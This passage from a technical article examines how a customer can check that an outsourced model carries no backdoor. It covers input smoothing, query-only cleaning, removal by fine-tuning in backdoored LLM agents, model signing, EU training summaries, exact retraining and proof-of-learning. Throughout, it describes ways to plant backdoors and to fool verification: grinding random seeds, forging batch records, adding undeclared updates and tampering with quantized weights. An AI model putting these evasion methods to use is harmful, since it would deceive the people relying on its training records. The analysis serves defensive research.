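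Even a perfect protocol would leave the backdoor in place. If Snoogle's backdoor responds to one ordinary application in a billion, it adds at most a ten-millionth of a percentage point to the error, so a verifier that tolerates one percentage point should accept the model. But Snoogle's clients submit such applications on purpose, so their rarity among ordinary applications doesn't protect the bank.

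Consulting more provers doesn't solve this. *Refereed Learning* (2025) considers a verifier that hears from two competing provers but sees only random labelled examples. In its lower-bound proof, which prover is right depends on a single input, and the verifier can't tell until that input appears in its sample. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem of trusting a model on one particular input by proposing models that prove their answers. That could work for questions with checkable answers, such as arithmetic, but nobody can prove when someone applies for a loan that they will repay it.

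### Blurring the input

Snoogle's trick depends on a tiny change to the application, so the bank could try to make tiny changes irrelevant. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed this defence in their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors. Instead of running the classifier once on an application $x$, the bank runs it on several copies with random noise added and averages the scores:

$$\bar h(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\,[\,h(x+t)\,], \qquad t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

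The number $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. If scores run from $-1$ (refuse) to $1$ (approve), then for any two applications

$$|\bar h(x) - \bar h(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\,\|x - x'\|$$

This holds for every classifier, even one built maliciously. With $\sigma = 40$, a change of size 1 can move the score by at most about 0.1, which would matter only to an applicant already near the borderline. A change of size 20 could move it by 1.92, almost the whole range, so the bound is useless against a trigger that large.

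The bank therefore needs to know how large the trigger change can be and set $\sigma$ well above it, a condition that Goldwasser and colleagues state. A trainer who knows how much noise the bank will add can plan for a larger change, and they note that a trainer can also make a backdoor less sensitive to noise. But raising $\sigma$ also blurs the differences between honest applications. The proven limit on the added error grows in proportion to $\sigma$, and it assumes that the correct answer changes smoothly from one application to the next. The bank can still measure the blurred classifier's accuracy on its own data. In the worst case, a backdoor might survive any amount of noise that leaves the classifier usable.

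A second way around the defence is to corrupt the answers for a whole group of similar inputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a tax authority whose contractor has hidden a list of favoured people in a fraud detector. The contractor can corrupt the answers for every input close to a favoured person's filing while barely changing accuracy over the whole population. Averaging over those inputs then returns the corrupted answer. This is consistent with the 2022 inequality, which guarantees only that similar inputs get similar scores, so the scores can all be wrong.

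For language models, it is often unclear what counts as a small change. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, so swapping a few words at random would not remove the trigger if the length stayed the same.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The 2024 paper by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues starts from an analogy they credit to Or Zamir, that people wash their hands without first checking for germs. The technique behind the paper dates from the 1980s. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random $u$, has the program compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then has it add the two results. The chance of an error in any of these three calls is at most 45%, so the majority answer over many choices of $u$ is almost certainly correct, even though the user never finds out which inputs were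 bad.

Suppose the bank applies this method to a model that sets credit limits, and the right limit is close to a linear function of the applicant's details. To get a limit for Alice, the bank picks two random points on a straight line that starts from her application. If the points lie 2 and 3 units away and the model gives $14,000 and $16,000, the line through those values reaches $10,000 at Alice's position, which is the estimate of her limit. The bank repeats this with new pairs and uses the median estimate. It never queries the model on Alice's application, so a secret entry for her has no effect. The contractor also couldn't have corrupted most of the other points, because each one taken by itself is distributed like an ordinary application, and the model has to be accurate on those.

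The formal guarantee constrains the cleaned output and makes no mention of backdoors. The bank fixes in advance what a clean model for its population would look like, without reference to the model it received. The cleaned output must be "essentially the same" as the clean model's, whichever accurate model the contractor supplied. Any backdoor exploits the contractor's freedom to choose among accurate models, and under this guarantee that freedom gives the contractor little or no advantage. In the linear case, the contractor can still steer each answer within the permitted margin of error.

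Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove such guarantees for three families of correct answers, and the requirements are steep:

- **Nearly linear functions.** The basic method multiplies errors by about 20 times the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, a model that is right to within $1 on nearly all ordinary applications yields limits that are right to within $400. A refined version amplifies errors less and removes any systematic bias, provided that the noise in the true labels is harmless.
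- **Nearly polynomial functions.** For a polynomial of degree $k$ in $n$ inputs, errors grow by a factor on the order of $(nk^2)^k$. With 20 inputs and degree 3, that is 5.8 million, leaving aside constants.
- **Yes-or-no functions with a few strong patterns.** This family includes decision trees that ask only a few questions. The bank uses the suspect model to find out which combinations of inputs matter, discards it, and estimates their weights from its own data. For trees that ask up to five questions about 32 yes-or-no inputs, the theorem requires the supplied model to be wrong in at most about one case in 37,000. The best tree has to be that accurate too, and loan repayment is nowhere near so predictable.

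All these methods only query the model, so the customer doesn't need the weights. It does need fresh labelled examples to confirm that the model is accurate, and some of the methods also need them for the cleaning itself. It must know the distribution of the inputs, which the theorems assume is uniform over a known region. Above all, it must have good reason to believe that the correct answers belong to one of these families. This is the only security assumption, and the customer can't always test it.

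Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that if the correct answers have no structure, a customer who can only query the model has no better option than training a new one. They cite a similar result, based on program obfuscation, for customers who hold the weights. They call their results preliminary and hope that others will find broader families that occur in real data. Nobody has a comparably simple description of the right answers for a general-purpose language model, so these theorems do not currently protect its users.

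### Training the model further

A customer who holds the weights can also try to destroy whatever the trainer hid by continuing the training on its own clean data. This defense is appealing because many customers fine-tune the models they buy anyway, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that it can fail completely. Every neural network has a counterpart of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answer to every input and has a gradient of zero for every loss function. Gradient steps therefore never change this counterpart or remove a backdoor it contains.

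In practice, a customer would probably notice a model that learns nothing from fine-tuning, and the theorem doesn't prove otherwise. It rules out a general guarantee, but experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary backdoors survive fine-tuning.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-weight language model they had trained to carry out tasks with software tools. They planted backdoors that, for example, made the model delete files or transfer money when a certain city or language appeared. The defender knew neither the trigger nor the harmful action. It installed a second backdoor and then trained that one away, hoping that the original would disappear with it.

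Installing the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 runs. In 15 runs the original survived intact, and in 19 its trigger set off the defender's action instead. Training the model to remove the second backdoor also removed most of the remaining original backdoors. The original attack then succeeded less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs with one training method and in 14 of 18 with another. If there was initially a 1% chance that the bank's model had been tampered with, a procedure that works in 35 of 40 cases would lower the chance of a working backdoor to about 0.13%.

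This gives about as much reassurance as a clean result from a good scanner, and it has the same weakness, because the planted backdoors weren't designed to resist the treatment. Even simple redundancy helped the attacker. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four backdoors together, the first step erased only about 36% of them. They also found traces of the original trigger inside the cleaned model, although it no longer led to the harmful action. They cite earlier work by Hubinger and others in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, and training against bad behaviour may have taught models to recognise their triggers better.

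Ordinary fine-tuning, which isn't meant to remove backdoors, is less effective at removing them. The backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* made a model reveal its operator's confidential instructions. After the model was fine-tuned to sort news articles, an unrelated task, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so its accuracy would have given the customer no reason for suspicion.

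Further training can even activate a backdoor. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists an attack in which the backdoor emerges only after the user fine-tunes the model. A scan on delivery would be too early to detect it.

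## Signed claims, open recipes and what a proof must add

Scans and treatments after delivery can miss a backdoor, so the bank also needs to know how the contractor made the weights. Customers today usually get the contractor's own account, sometimes with a digital signature.

### Signatures and lists of ingredients

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a free tool for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version in April 2025, and OpenSSF (2025) credits contributors at Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and other large companies. The contractor runs the tool on the finished model to hash every file and sign the list of hashes. The bank checks the files it receives against that list, so it would notice if anyone had changed even one weight in transit. The signer can use an ordinary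 key pair, a certificate, or Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to an online account. With Sigstore, the bank has to specify whose signature it expects and which login provider vouches for that identity, as the instructions in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show.

Google (2023) gave PoisonGPT as an example of what signing could expose. Researchers altered an open language model to spread a false claim and uploaded it under a name very similar to the original developer's. If models were generally signed, such a model would either fail verification or be traceable to whoever altered it. OpenSSF adds that one team usually trains a large model and another deploys it, so there are many chances for someone to swap the file.

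All of this protects the bank and an honest contractor against outsiders. If Snoogle is the attacker, it signs the backdoored classifier with its own key, and the signature is valid. *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) lists several dangers of downloading models, including malicious replacements and models trained on poisoned data. A signature on the file exposes the replacement but not the poisoned data. It is still worth having, because Snoogle couldn't later deny delivering this exact file.

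On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming any algorithms. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, so signatures built on those standards are the safer choice for a model that will stay in use for years.

Google acknowledged in 2023 that signing "cannot answer every question" about a model, and recommended adding *provenance records* in the SLSA format. SLSA was developed for ordinary software and describes a program's source code and how it was built. Such a record is most trustworthy when an independent party runs the build system and signs the record, because then the program's author can't easily falsify it. A contractor who trains a model on its own machines controls both the training run and the record, so it could falsify the record.

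A *bill of materials* for a model lists the base model, the datasets and the software libraries with their versions. If researchers later discover that a public dataset contained poisoned records, the bank can look up whether its classifier used that dataset. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, is working on signed records like these, and its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes the goal as "tamper-proof" metadata. An Internet-Draft by Sharif covers signed statements about the training data as well as the weights. (Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and this one is not a standard.) However, a signature on the list exposes only changes made after signing, so it would not catch a contractor who trained on 250 poisoned documents and left them off the list before signing it.

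### The EU's training summary, and regulators as verifiers

The EU's AI Act now requires a public list of this kind. Anyone who provides a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, must publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) supplies the form and calls it a "common minimal baseline". Providers describe their public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. The obligation has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

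In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) looked for public summaries of training content in January 2026, seven months before enforcement began. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller providers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and scored all five on up to 242 points. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, got 92.9% for transparency, while the Phi-4 document got 33.3%. Where the form asks about public data, the Phi-4 document contains an assurance that Microsoft obeys privacy law.

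The scores mostly measure how well each provider filled in the form, and are weak evidence of whether the answers are true. Correctness was one of the criteria, but the evaluators worked from the published text and had no access to the training runs. For example, Bria AI stated that it had trained its image model only on licensed data. The template requires relatively little further detail from a provider who states this, and Bria's summary scored 87%. There is no reason to doubt Bria's statement, but a provider who made the same statement falsely would have just as little to fill in.

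Besides reading the form, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on somebody else's model.

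A regulator can therefore demand internal records that a trainer would refuse to show a bank, and it can penalize lying. The whistleblower channel may matter most, since an employee might know about tampering that no test of the weights would reveal. But the records still come from the trainer, and the regulator's tests of the finished model are limited by the same theorems and unreliable scanners as everyone else's. To check a training run, it needs the same technical evidence as a customer. These powers wouldn't help the bank anyway, because its loan classifier isn't a general-purpose model.

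### Training the model again

Some developers publish enough for a sceptic to repeat the whole training run. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released its latest such models on 30 November 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five language models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, together with their training data, code and 1,707 checkpoints. Ai2 also published the full training state, which a second party needs to continue a run exactly.

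At an assumed $5 per GPU-hour, repeating the main training stage of the smallest Olmicro model costs only about $1,000. It takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours. The same stage for the largest model takes about a week on 16 such machines, or 21,504 GPU-hours, and costs about $108,000.

Costs rise quickly from there. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Repeating the run would cost somewhat less, because Ai2 ran each of the later stages several times with different settings, and a second party that knows which settings worked best can skip the others. But those stages took only about nine of the 56 days. A customer that repeats the run therefore pays for most of the training twice, and it ends up with its own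 copy of the model and no longer needs the contractor's. Full retraining makes more sense for a public model, where one laboratory could do it and thousands of users could benefit, provided they trust the laboratory.

A second run may not produce the same weights, even with the same random seed. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide for users of its chips, distinguishes two goals. *Seeded* training fixes the random choices and adds little overhead. *Bitwise-deterministic* training also makes the result of every arithmetic operation identical to the last binary digit, which can slow the run down. The difference matters because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in another order can give a slightly different sum. In *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), every experiment had a fixed seed, yet repeated runs of the same configuration differed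 in loss by up to about 0.02, and this noise sometimes determined whether a run stalled.

With enough care, a training run can be repeated exactly. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, report that the 8-billion-weight Marin model remained reproducible bit for bit through repeated interruptions and moves between different types of hardware. But this was the team's own run, on software it had built for the purpose. An outsider would need the same software and comparable machines to repeat it.

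Marin also shows that a recipe may not exist in full until the run is over. The team changed the data mixture, learning rate and batch size during the run. According to Marin's retrospective, when the team trained a larger model with 32 billion weights, the loss became unstable at around 70,000 to 80,000 steps and they had to intervene. Anyone repeating the run has to make the same changes at the same steps. A bank that lets its contractor revise the recipe during training has a problem, because each revision could be an honest repair or an excuse for tampering.

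ByteDance compares training runs bit for bit to find bugs. Its system, described in *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), fingerprints intermediate results at fixed points in the model and reports the first point where two runs differ. Zhou and colleagues consider complete determinism too much overhead for production. They instead control the harmless sources of variation, and found that this was enough to make even runs on different training software match. In eight months, the system helped diagnose 20 bugs.

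One of those bugs, in a run on about a thousand GPUs, occasionally corrupted a few rows of the table that turns tokens into numbers. At the first affected step, the loss changed by about 0.00001. When an alarm eventually went off, experts investigated for five days and found nothing. The bug was accidental, but a deliberate change could be just as small, and a verifier who ignored small differences would miss either one. Zhou and colleagues reject comparisons with a tolerance for this reason.

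The same system also found more than 21 cases in which hardware had silently corrupted data. An honest contractor with one faulty GPU would fail an exact comparison, which is a failure of completeness. OpGuard also assumes that the engineers are honest, since its fingerprints come from the machines that do the training.

### The six premises

Suppose that the bank could afford to repeat the run and that the results matched exactly. It would then know that

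$$W = \mathrm{Train}(R, D, r)$$

where $W$ is the delivered weights, $R$ the declared recipe (apart from its seed), $D$ the declared data and $r$ the random choices. This is close to what the bank wants, but not all of it. To trust the weights as much as if it had done the training itself, the bank needs six premises:

1. The trainer ran the declared recipe.
2. It ran the recipe on the declared data.
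3. The trainer did not choose the randomness.
4. The trainer added nothing to the run.
5. The delivered weights are the output of that run.
6. The declared recipe and data are themselves acceptable.

Even a model that satisfies all six premises can have accidental weaknesses, such as relying on grass to recognise cows, but the bank knows that the trainer didn't put them there. A broken premise doesn't prove harm, since a contractor might lose ten loan records by accident. But each premise can fail in a way that cheats the bank while the other five hold.

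The bank and Snoogle have agreed on a recipe that counts every default equally in the loss. Snoogle changes the program so that defaults by customers of one car dealer count only a tenth as much. It uses the bank's data and seed, adds no steps, and delivers a classifier that approves that dealer's customers too easily.

Snoogle could also get the same effect by running the agreed program on altered data. It could leave out, from the million past loans the bank supplied, the 2,000 on which the dealer's customers defaulted. If the bank then asked for evidence that particular loans were in the training data, Snoogle could answer honestly for every loan except those 2,000. The bank needs evidence about the complete dataset to catch the omission, because correct answers about included loans, however many, don't rule out a few missing ones.

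Randomness is easier to overlook. Suppose that Snoogle has a friend whose application only one honest training run in a thousand would approve, and that each run takes a minute. Snoogle trains the classifier with 3,000 different seeds, which takes 50 hours, and keeps one that approves the friend. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{3000} \approx 95\%$$

Snoogle then hands over the seed with the model. However often the bank repeats the run, it will find nothing wrong. Unlike the cryptographic backdoors, this trick requires no special mathematics, but it gives Snoogle only one favourable decision instead of a key that works on every application.

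The bank can prevent this by supplying the seed, as long as Snoogle has already committed to the recipe and data. If Snoogle knew the seed first, it could try 3,000 slightly different learning rates instead. Nondeterminism leaves a smaller gap, because when two runs with the same seed can differ, a trainer can repeat the run and keep the result it prefers. Nobody can afford thousands of full runs of a large language model, but trying several versions of the last stages and keeping the best is normal practice, as the Olmo 3 team's account shows.

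A trainer can also perform every declared step correctly but add an undeclared update between two of them. Suppose that after step 500, Snoogle makes one more update using its own examples, then continues with step 501. A verifier that recomputes the two steps separately will find both correct, so it must also check that step 501 started from exactly the weights that step 500 produced.

The bank can check the delivery premise by comparing the hash of the file with the hash of the run's final weights, but only if the trainer delivers those weights unchanged. Trainers often *quantize* a model before delivery, which means rounding its weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The hashes then differ even if everyone is honest. Sharif's draft cites a 2025 demonstration in which tampering with quantized models succeeded 88.7% of the time while the models passed standard security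 checks. The draft provides for signatures on both the original and the quantized version, but two valid signatures don't show that one file came from the other. The bank therefore has to check the rounding like any other step of the recipe.

Finally, the bank can end up with a backdoor even if training goes as declared. For instance, an outsider may have planted false records in the bank's loan files years ago (data poisoning). Someone competent therefore also has to examine the recipe and the data, which is difficult if the contractor treats them as trade secrets.

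Existing evidence covers this list unevenly. A signature links the delivered file to a signer but not to a training run, so it doesn't fully establish any of the six. If full retraining reproduces the weights exactly, that settles the questions of recipe, data, additions and delivery, because the weights are the same as if Snoogle had followed the declared plan, whatever it actually did. The bank would still have to find out who picked the seed and whether the plan was a good one.

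### Different data, nearly the same weights

An exact match is stronger evidence about the weights than about how they were trained, because different data can produce the same weights. In the example from the beginning, a weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1 became 1.95. A batch's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients. Two loans with gradients of 0.2 and 0.8 average 0.5, and so do two others with gradients of 0.4 and 0.6. Someone who sees only the change from 2 to 1.95 can't tell which pair the trainer used.

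With billions of weights, two unrelated batches will almost never agree on all of them. But some exact coincidences are trivial. If the trainer computes each gradient over the whole dataset, listing every loan twice leaves the average unchanged. And a verifier who has to allow for nondeterminism accepts near misses as well. Suppose that the trainer used batch $B$ but names batch $B'$ in its record. Starting from the same weights, the two resulting sets of weights differ by

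$$\|\theta'_{t+1} - \theta_{t+1}\| = \eta \, \|\nabla L(\theta_t; B') - \nabla L(\theta_t; B)\|$$

If this is smaller than the verifier's tolerance $\tau$, the false record passes. For instance, with a learning rate of 0.001 and gradients that lie 0.05 apart, the weights end up 0.00005 apart, and a verifier with a tolerance of 0.0001 accepts either batch. The trainer can therefore name data it didn't use, and a check of the weights won't expose it. This is called *forgeability*. The trainer has many batches to search, since there are about $10^{60}$ ways to pick 32 loans from a thousand. Whether it can find a close enough substitute for a particular batch depends on the model and on how unusual the batch is.

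How much a forged record matters depends on why the customer wants to know about the data. A bank that worries only about backdoors may not mind one if the weights are practically the same as those the declared data would have produced. But small differences can add up, because a verifier who starts each check from the trainer's own recorded weights allows a new error at every step. If a trainer uses the full tolerance of 0.0001 in the same direction for 1,000 steps, it can move a weight by 0.1, plus any further drift those changes cause. Whether that is enough for a backdoor depends on the model, but the bank has to consider this total when it sets the tolerance for a single step.

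Other customers need to know how the model was actually trained. A hospital, for example, may need to know that a contractor didn't train on the records of patients who had refused consent. The contractor could have used those records and then named substitutes that lead to nearly the same weights. Even a perfect reconstruction of the model from permitted data would show only that the contractor *could* have made it that way, so the hospital needs evidence from the time of the run. It helps if the contractor commits to a dataset before training, because it then has to find its substitutes within that dataset. But the commitment doesn't by itself prove that the contractor used nothing else.

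### How determined is the attacker?

The same piece of evidence can be nearly conclusive against one attacker and almost worthless against another. It is useful to distinguish three grades.

The mildest attacker is a contractor that has no interest in the bank's loans and only wants to save computation, for example by charging for 200 training steps while running 100. Evidence stops this contractor if faking it takes at least as much computation as doing the work. Random spot checks work well against this kind of cheating. If half of the 200 steps are false and the verifier recomputes ten at random, the contractor has only a 0.08% chance of escaping detection. Skipping a single step would be much safer for the contractor, but would save only half a percent of the computation.

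A contractor who fears being caught will take larger liberties when the odds are good. Cryptographers call this a *covert* adversary. If cheating would gain it an amount $G$, detection would cost it a penalty $F$, and the verifier catches it with probability $p$, then cheating pays on average when

$$(1-p)\,G > p\,F$$

With a penalty of €15 million, the fixed sum in the EU's rules, a contractor that needs to falsify only one of the 200 steps faces a 5% risk of detection under the same spot check, so cheating pays if it gains more than about €790,000. If it has to falsify ten steps, the risk is 40.85% and the threshold rises to about €10.4 million. Evidence that is far from conclusive can therefore deter a company with a reputation and assets to lose. But someone must be able to impose the penalty, and a contractor caught with one wrong step can blame a faulty GPU. Since hardware does occasionally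 corrupt data, a court might believe that explanation. The threat works better if the verifier can tell a random fault from a change that served a purpose.

The most demanding standard is protection against any feasible attacker, meaning anyone who can't break standard cryptography or perform impossibly long computations. Such an attacker may be willing to spend more on cheating than honest training would cost, and may not care about fines. It could be an employee about to leave the country or a foreign intelligence service that has broken into the contractor's systems. A 5% risk of detection wouldn't deter either of them. To catch a single false step with 99% probability, a verifier who picks steps at random has to recompute 198 of the run's 200 steps.

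## Proof-of-learning: showing that the work of training was done

The easiest of these attackers to deal with is the contractor who only wants to save computation, and the best-known scheme for checking a training record was designed to catch that kind of cheat. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that trainers keep a transcript of the run and offer it as evidence that they did the work. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) had already described a way to replay selected parts of a run, in which the trainer saves checkpoints and the indices of the training data, and a verifier later chooses which batches to check.

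Jia and colleagues had two uses in mind. The first was settling ownership disputes. Suppose a former employee copies a bank's loan classifier and claims to have trained it. Both sides hold the same weights, but only the bank has the history of how they were trained, so a court could ask each side for its transcript. The second was distributed training, in which a model's owner divides the work among many computers that it may not control. Some may be faulty or malicious and return wrong updates, so the owner asks each for a transcript of its share.

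### Keeping the record and replaying it

During the run, the trainer records:

- the weights after every $k$ steps,
- the indices of the examples in each batch,
- a hash of those examples, so that it can't invent suitable data afterwards,
- the settings for each step, such as the learning rate and the update rule.

The trainer encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp. A thief who steals the weights later can't copy the record or claim to have published it first.

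The verifier starts by checking the initial weights. If the trainer says they were random, the verifier uses a statistical test to compare each layer with the distribution the trainer named. In the experiments, this test rejected one network's weights after seven training steps on average and another's after a single step, when both networks were still barely better than guessing. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs a transcript too, and the chance of wrongly rejecting honest work grows with each transcript in the chain. If an honest transcript passes 99% of the time, a chain of ten passes only about 90% of the time.

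Next, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints, and picks the largest moves in each *epoch* (one pass through the training data). Honest updates tend to be small, whereas an invented history that ends in stolen weights is likely to contain a large jump somewhere. For each chosen segment, the verifier loads the checkpoint at its start, checks the hashes of the data, and repeats the $k$ steps. It accepts the segment if

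$$\|W'_{t+k} - W_{t+k}\| \le \delta$$

where $W_{t+k}$ stands for the recorded weights, $W'_{t+k}$ for the verifier's own result and $\delta$ for the tolerance.

Suppose a model has just two weights, the learning rate is 0.1, and the trainer saves a checkpoint every two steps. One checkpoint is (2.00, 0.60). The verifier loads it, runs the first recorded batch and gets the gradient (1.0, 0.5), so the weights move to (1.90, 0.55). The second batch gives the gradient (1.6, 0.3), and the weights move to (1.74, 0.52). The trainer's next checkpoint is (1.7403, 0.5196). The two results differ by 0.0003 and 0.0004, a distance of 0.0005. With a tolerance of 0.001, the segment passes. If the trainer had recorded (1.77, 0.48), the distance would be 0.05 and the segment would fail.

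The tolerance has to be larger than any error an honest replay produces, and smaller than the distance $d_{ref}$ between two models that different people trained independently on the same data:

$$\max_t \varepsilon_{repr}(t) < \delta < d_{ref}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{repr}(t)$ is the error when an honest verifier replays the segment that starts at step $t$.

### Experiments and costs

Jia and colleagues tested this on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, which they trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps each. Two independently trained copies of ResNet-20 ended up about 71 units apart. Replaying single steps, each from the recorded weights, gave errors of at most about 0.1% of that distance, so a verifier could set a tolerance well between the two. But replaying the whole run from the beginning, with the same initial weights and batches, gave an error of about 96% of that distance,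 which made the copy almost as far from the original as an unrelated model.

Software settings meant to remove nondeterminism cut this error to about 57% for ResNet-20, but they also slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. They didn't help with ResNet-50. Engineers have since become better at removing nondeterminism, as the bit-for-bit reproducible Marin run shows, but in 2021 the result was a good reason to replay only short segments.

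Short segments require many checkpoints. If an epoch has $S$ steps and the verifier replays $Q$ segments from each epoch, then

$$\text{checkpoints per epoch} = \frac{S}{k}, \qquad \text{share of training repeated} = \frac{Qk}{S}$$

The product of the two is always $Q$, so the trainer can store less only if the verifier recomputes more. With 390 steps per epoch and a checkpoint every 39 steps, the trainer stores 2,000 checkpoints over the whole run, and a verifier who replays one segment per epoch repeats 10% of the training. If the trainer saves one checkpoint per epoch, as is common practice, the same verifier has to repeat all of the training.

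Storing a large model's checkpoints is a burden in itself. Jia and colleagues halve the space needed by saving each weight in two bytes instead of four, but a model with 8 billion weights still takes up 16 gigabytes per checkpoint, or 16 terabytes for a thousand checkpoints. Keeping only hashes would take far less space, but they decided against it because a replay that is off by a tiny amount produces a completely different hash.

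The verifier also needs the training data for every segment it replays. A verifier that checks one step in each of the 200 epochs would see about 40% of the examples, and one that checks 39 steps per epoch would see nearly all of them. This is no problem for a bank that supplied the data, but a contractor that considers its own data a trade secret may refuse to share it.

### A thief and a saboteur have different budgets

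What the scheme should guarantee is a statement about costs. If $C_V$ is the cost of verifying, $C_T$ the cost of honest training and $C_A$ the cost to an attacker of producing a false transcript that passes, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}[C_V] \le \mathbb{E}[C_T] \le \mathbb{E}[C_A]$$

By this definition, a forgery that takes as much work as honest training doesn't count as a failure. This makes sense for ownership disputes, because a thief who has to do that much work could have trained a model instead.

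Comparing the cost of forgery with the cost of honest training makes much less sense for Snoogle, the contractor with a backdoor to sell. Suppose that honest training costs $1,000, forging a clean-looking transcript for a backdoored classifier costs $20,000, and the backdoor brings in $100,000. Forgery costs far more than honest training, so the inequality holds, but Snoogle still makes a large profit. An employee with a grudge might not be motivated by money at all.

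Snoogle also knows more than the thief. Jia and colleagues assume that the thief has the weights, settings and data, but not the random choices the real trainer made. Snoogle is the real trainer, so it knows those choices. It may not need to forge anything. If it tampered only with the random numbers, as in the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, its transcript is genuine and every replay succeeds.

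### Broken checks and missing theory

The original scheme also failed against the kind of attacker it was designed to stop. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), several of whom had designed the scheme, showed that a prover could pass its checks without honest training. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how optimisation works in deep learning.

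Proof-of-learning lacks, among other things, an adequate model of the noise in training. A verifier needs to know how large an honest error can get, on any step and any reasonable hardware. The 2021 analysis assumes that each step adds an independent random amount drawn from the same distribution, but real noise has more specific causes. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) point to software that times several ways of doing a calculation and picks the fastest, which changes the order in which the computer adds numbers. Nothing guarantees that these errors are independent from step to step. Without a theory that predicts them, the verifier has to measure them and hope that the measurements cover the worst case.

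There is also no proof that forging a transcript takes as much computation as training. A forger can use any training path that passes verification. Jia and colleagues argued that a thief has practically no chance of recovering the original path, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the length of the run, but that doesn't rule out finding another. They also tried working backwards from the finished weights, which took roughly ten times as much computation as training or more. They conjectured that this method always takes at least as much computation as training, but said they knew of no way to prove it, and a proof wouldn't cover other methods.

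How much the missing theory matters depends on the tolerance. Jia and colleagues suggested, as a rule of thumb, the average size of a few training updates, which is generous because it accepts a checkpoint that is off by about a whole step. Suliman and colleagues argue that an informed verifier would set the tolerance no higher than the errors it measures in honest replays. They compared these errors with those from the best published attempts to substitute other data in a record. The substitutes' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier with a tight tolerance would have caught them.

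This makes forgeability less alarming in practice than it looks in theory, although the result covers only known methods of substituting data. Other researchers have proposed a tolerance of zero. Suliman and colleagues agree that this can work if the verifier has the original hardware and software, and that it may be necessary for sensitive uses such as medical data. They say it is often impossible otherwise.

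### Repairs

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed robustness to forged proofs and scaling to the largest models as unsolved. Since 2022, researchers have proposed fixes with different tradeoffs.

In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) aim to make cheating unprofitable rather than to catch every cheat. They designed their scheme for blockchains, where useful training would replace the wasteful calculations behind currencies such as Bitcoin, but they also recommend it for outsourced training, such as for credit evaluation. The trainer must use assigned random seeds, and the verifier replays stages picked at random. With the seeds fixed, only rounding differences between machines remain, so the tolerance can be very small. Random selection also makes it harder for a cheat to plan around the checks than if the verifier were known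 to check the largest updates.

The share of the training that this verifier repeats shrinks as the run gets longer, in proportion to $(\log E)/E$ for $E$ epochs. Ignoring constants, that is 4.6% for 100 epochs and 0.7% for 1,000. A trainer who skips more work saves more money but is also more likely to lose the payment. That risk should deter a contractor who cares about profit, but it would hardly deter a saboteur. Zhao and colleagues mention the ByteDance intern as a reason to check training runs, yet they treat protection against irrational attackers as a possible extension.

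*SEDULity* (2025), another blockchain design, drops the tolerance. The verifiers replay random stages and compare hashes of the weights, which works only if their machines reproduce the trainer's result exactly. Several verifiers share the work, and if one finds a false stage, the others repeat it to confirm. Ten verifiers who each replay 10 of 200 stages have about a 40% chance of checking any particular stage, and together they do half as much computation as the full training run.

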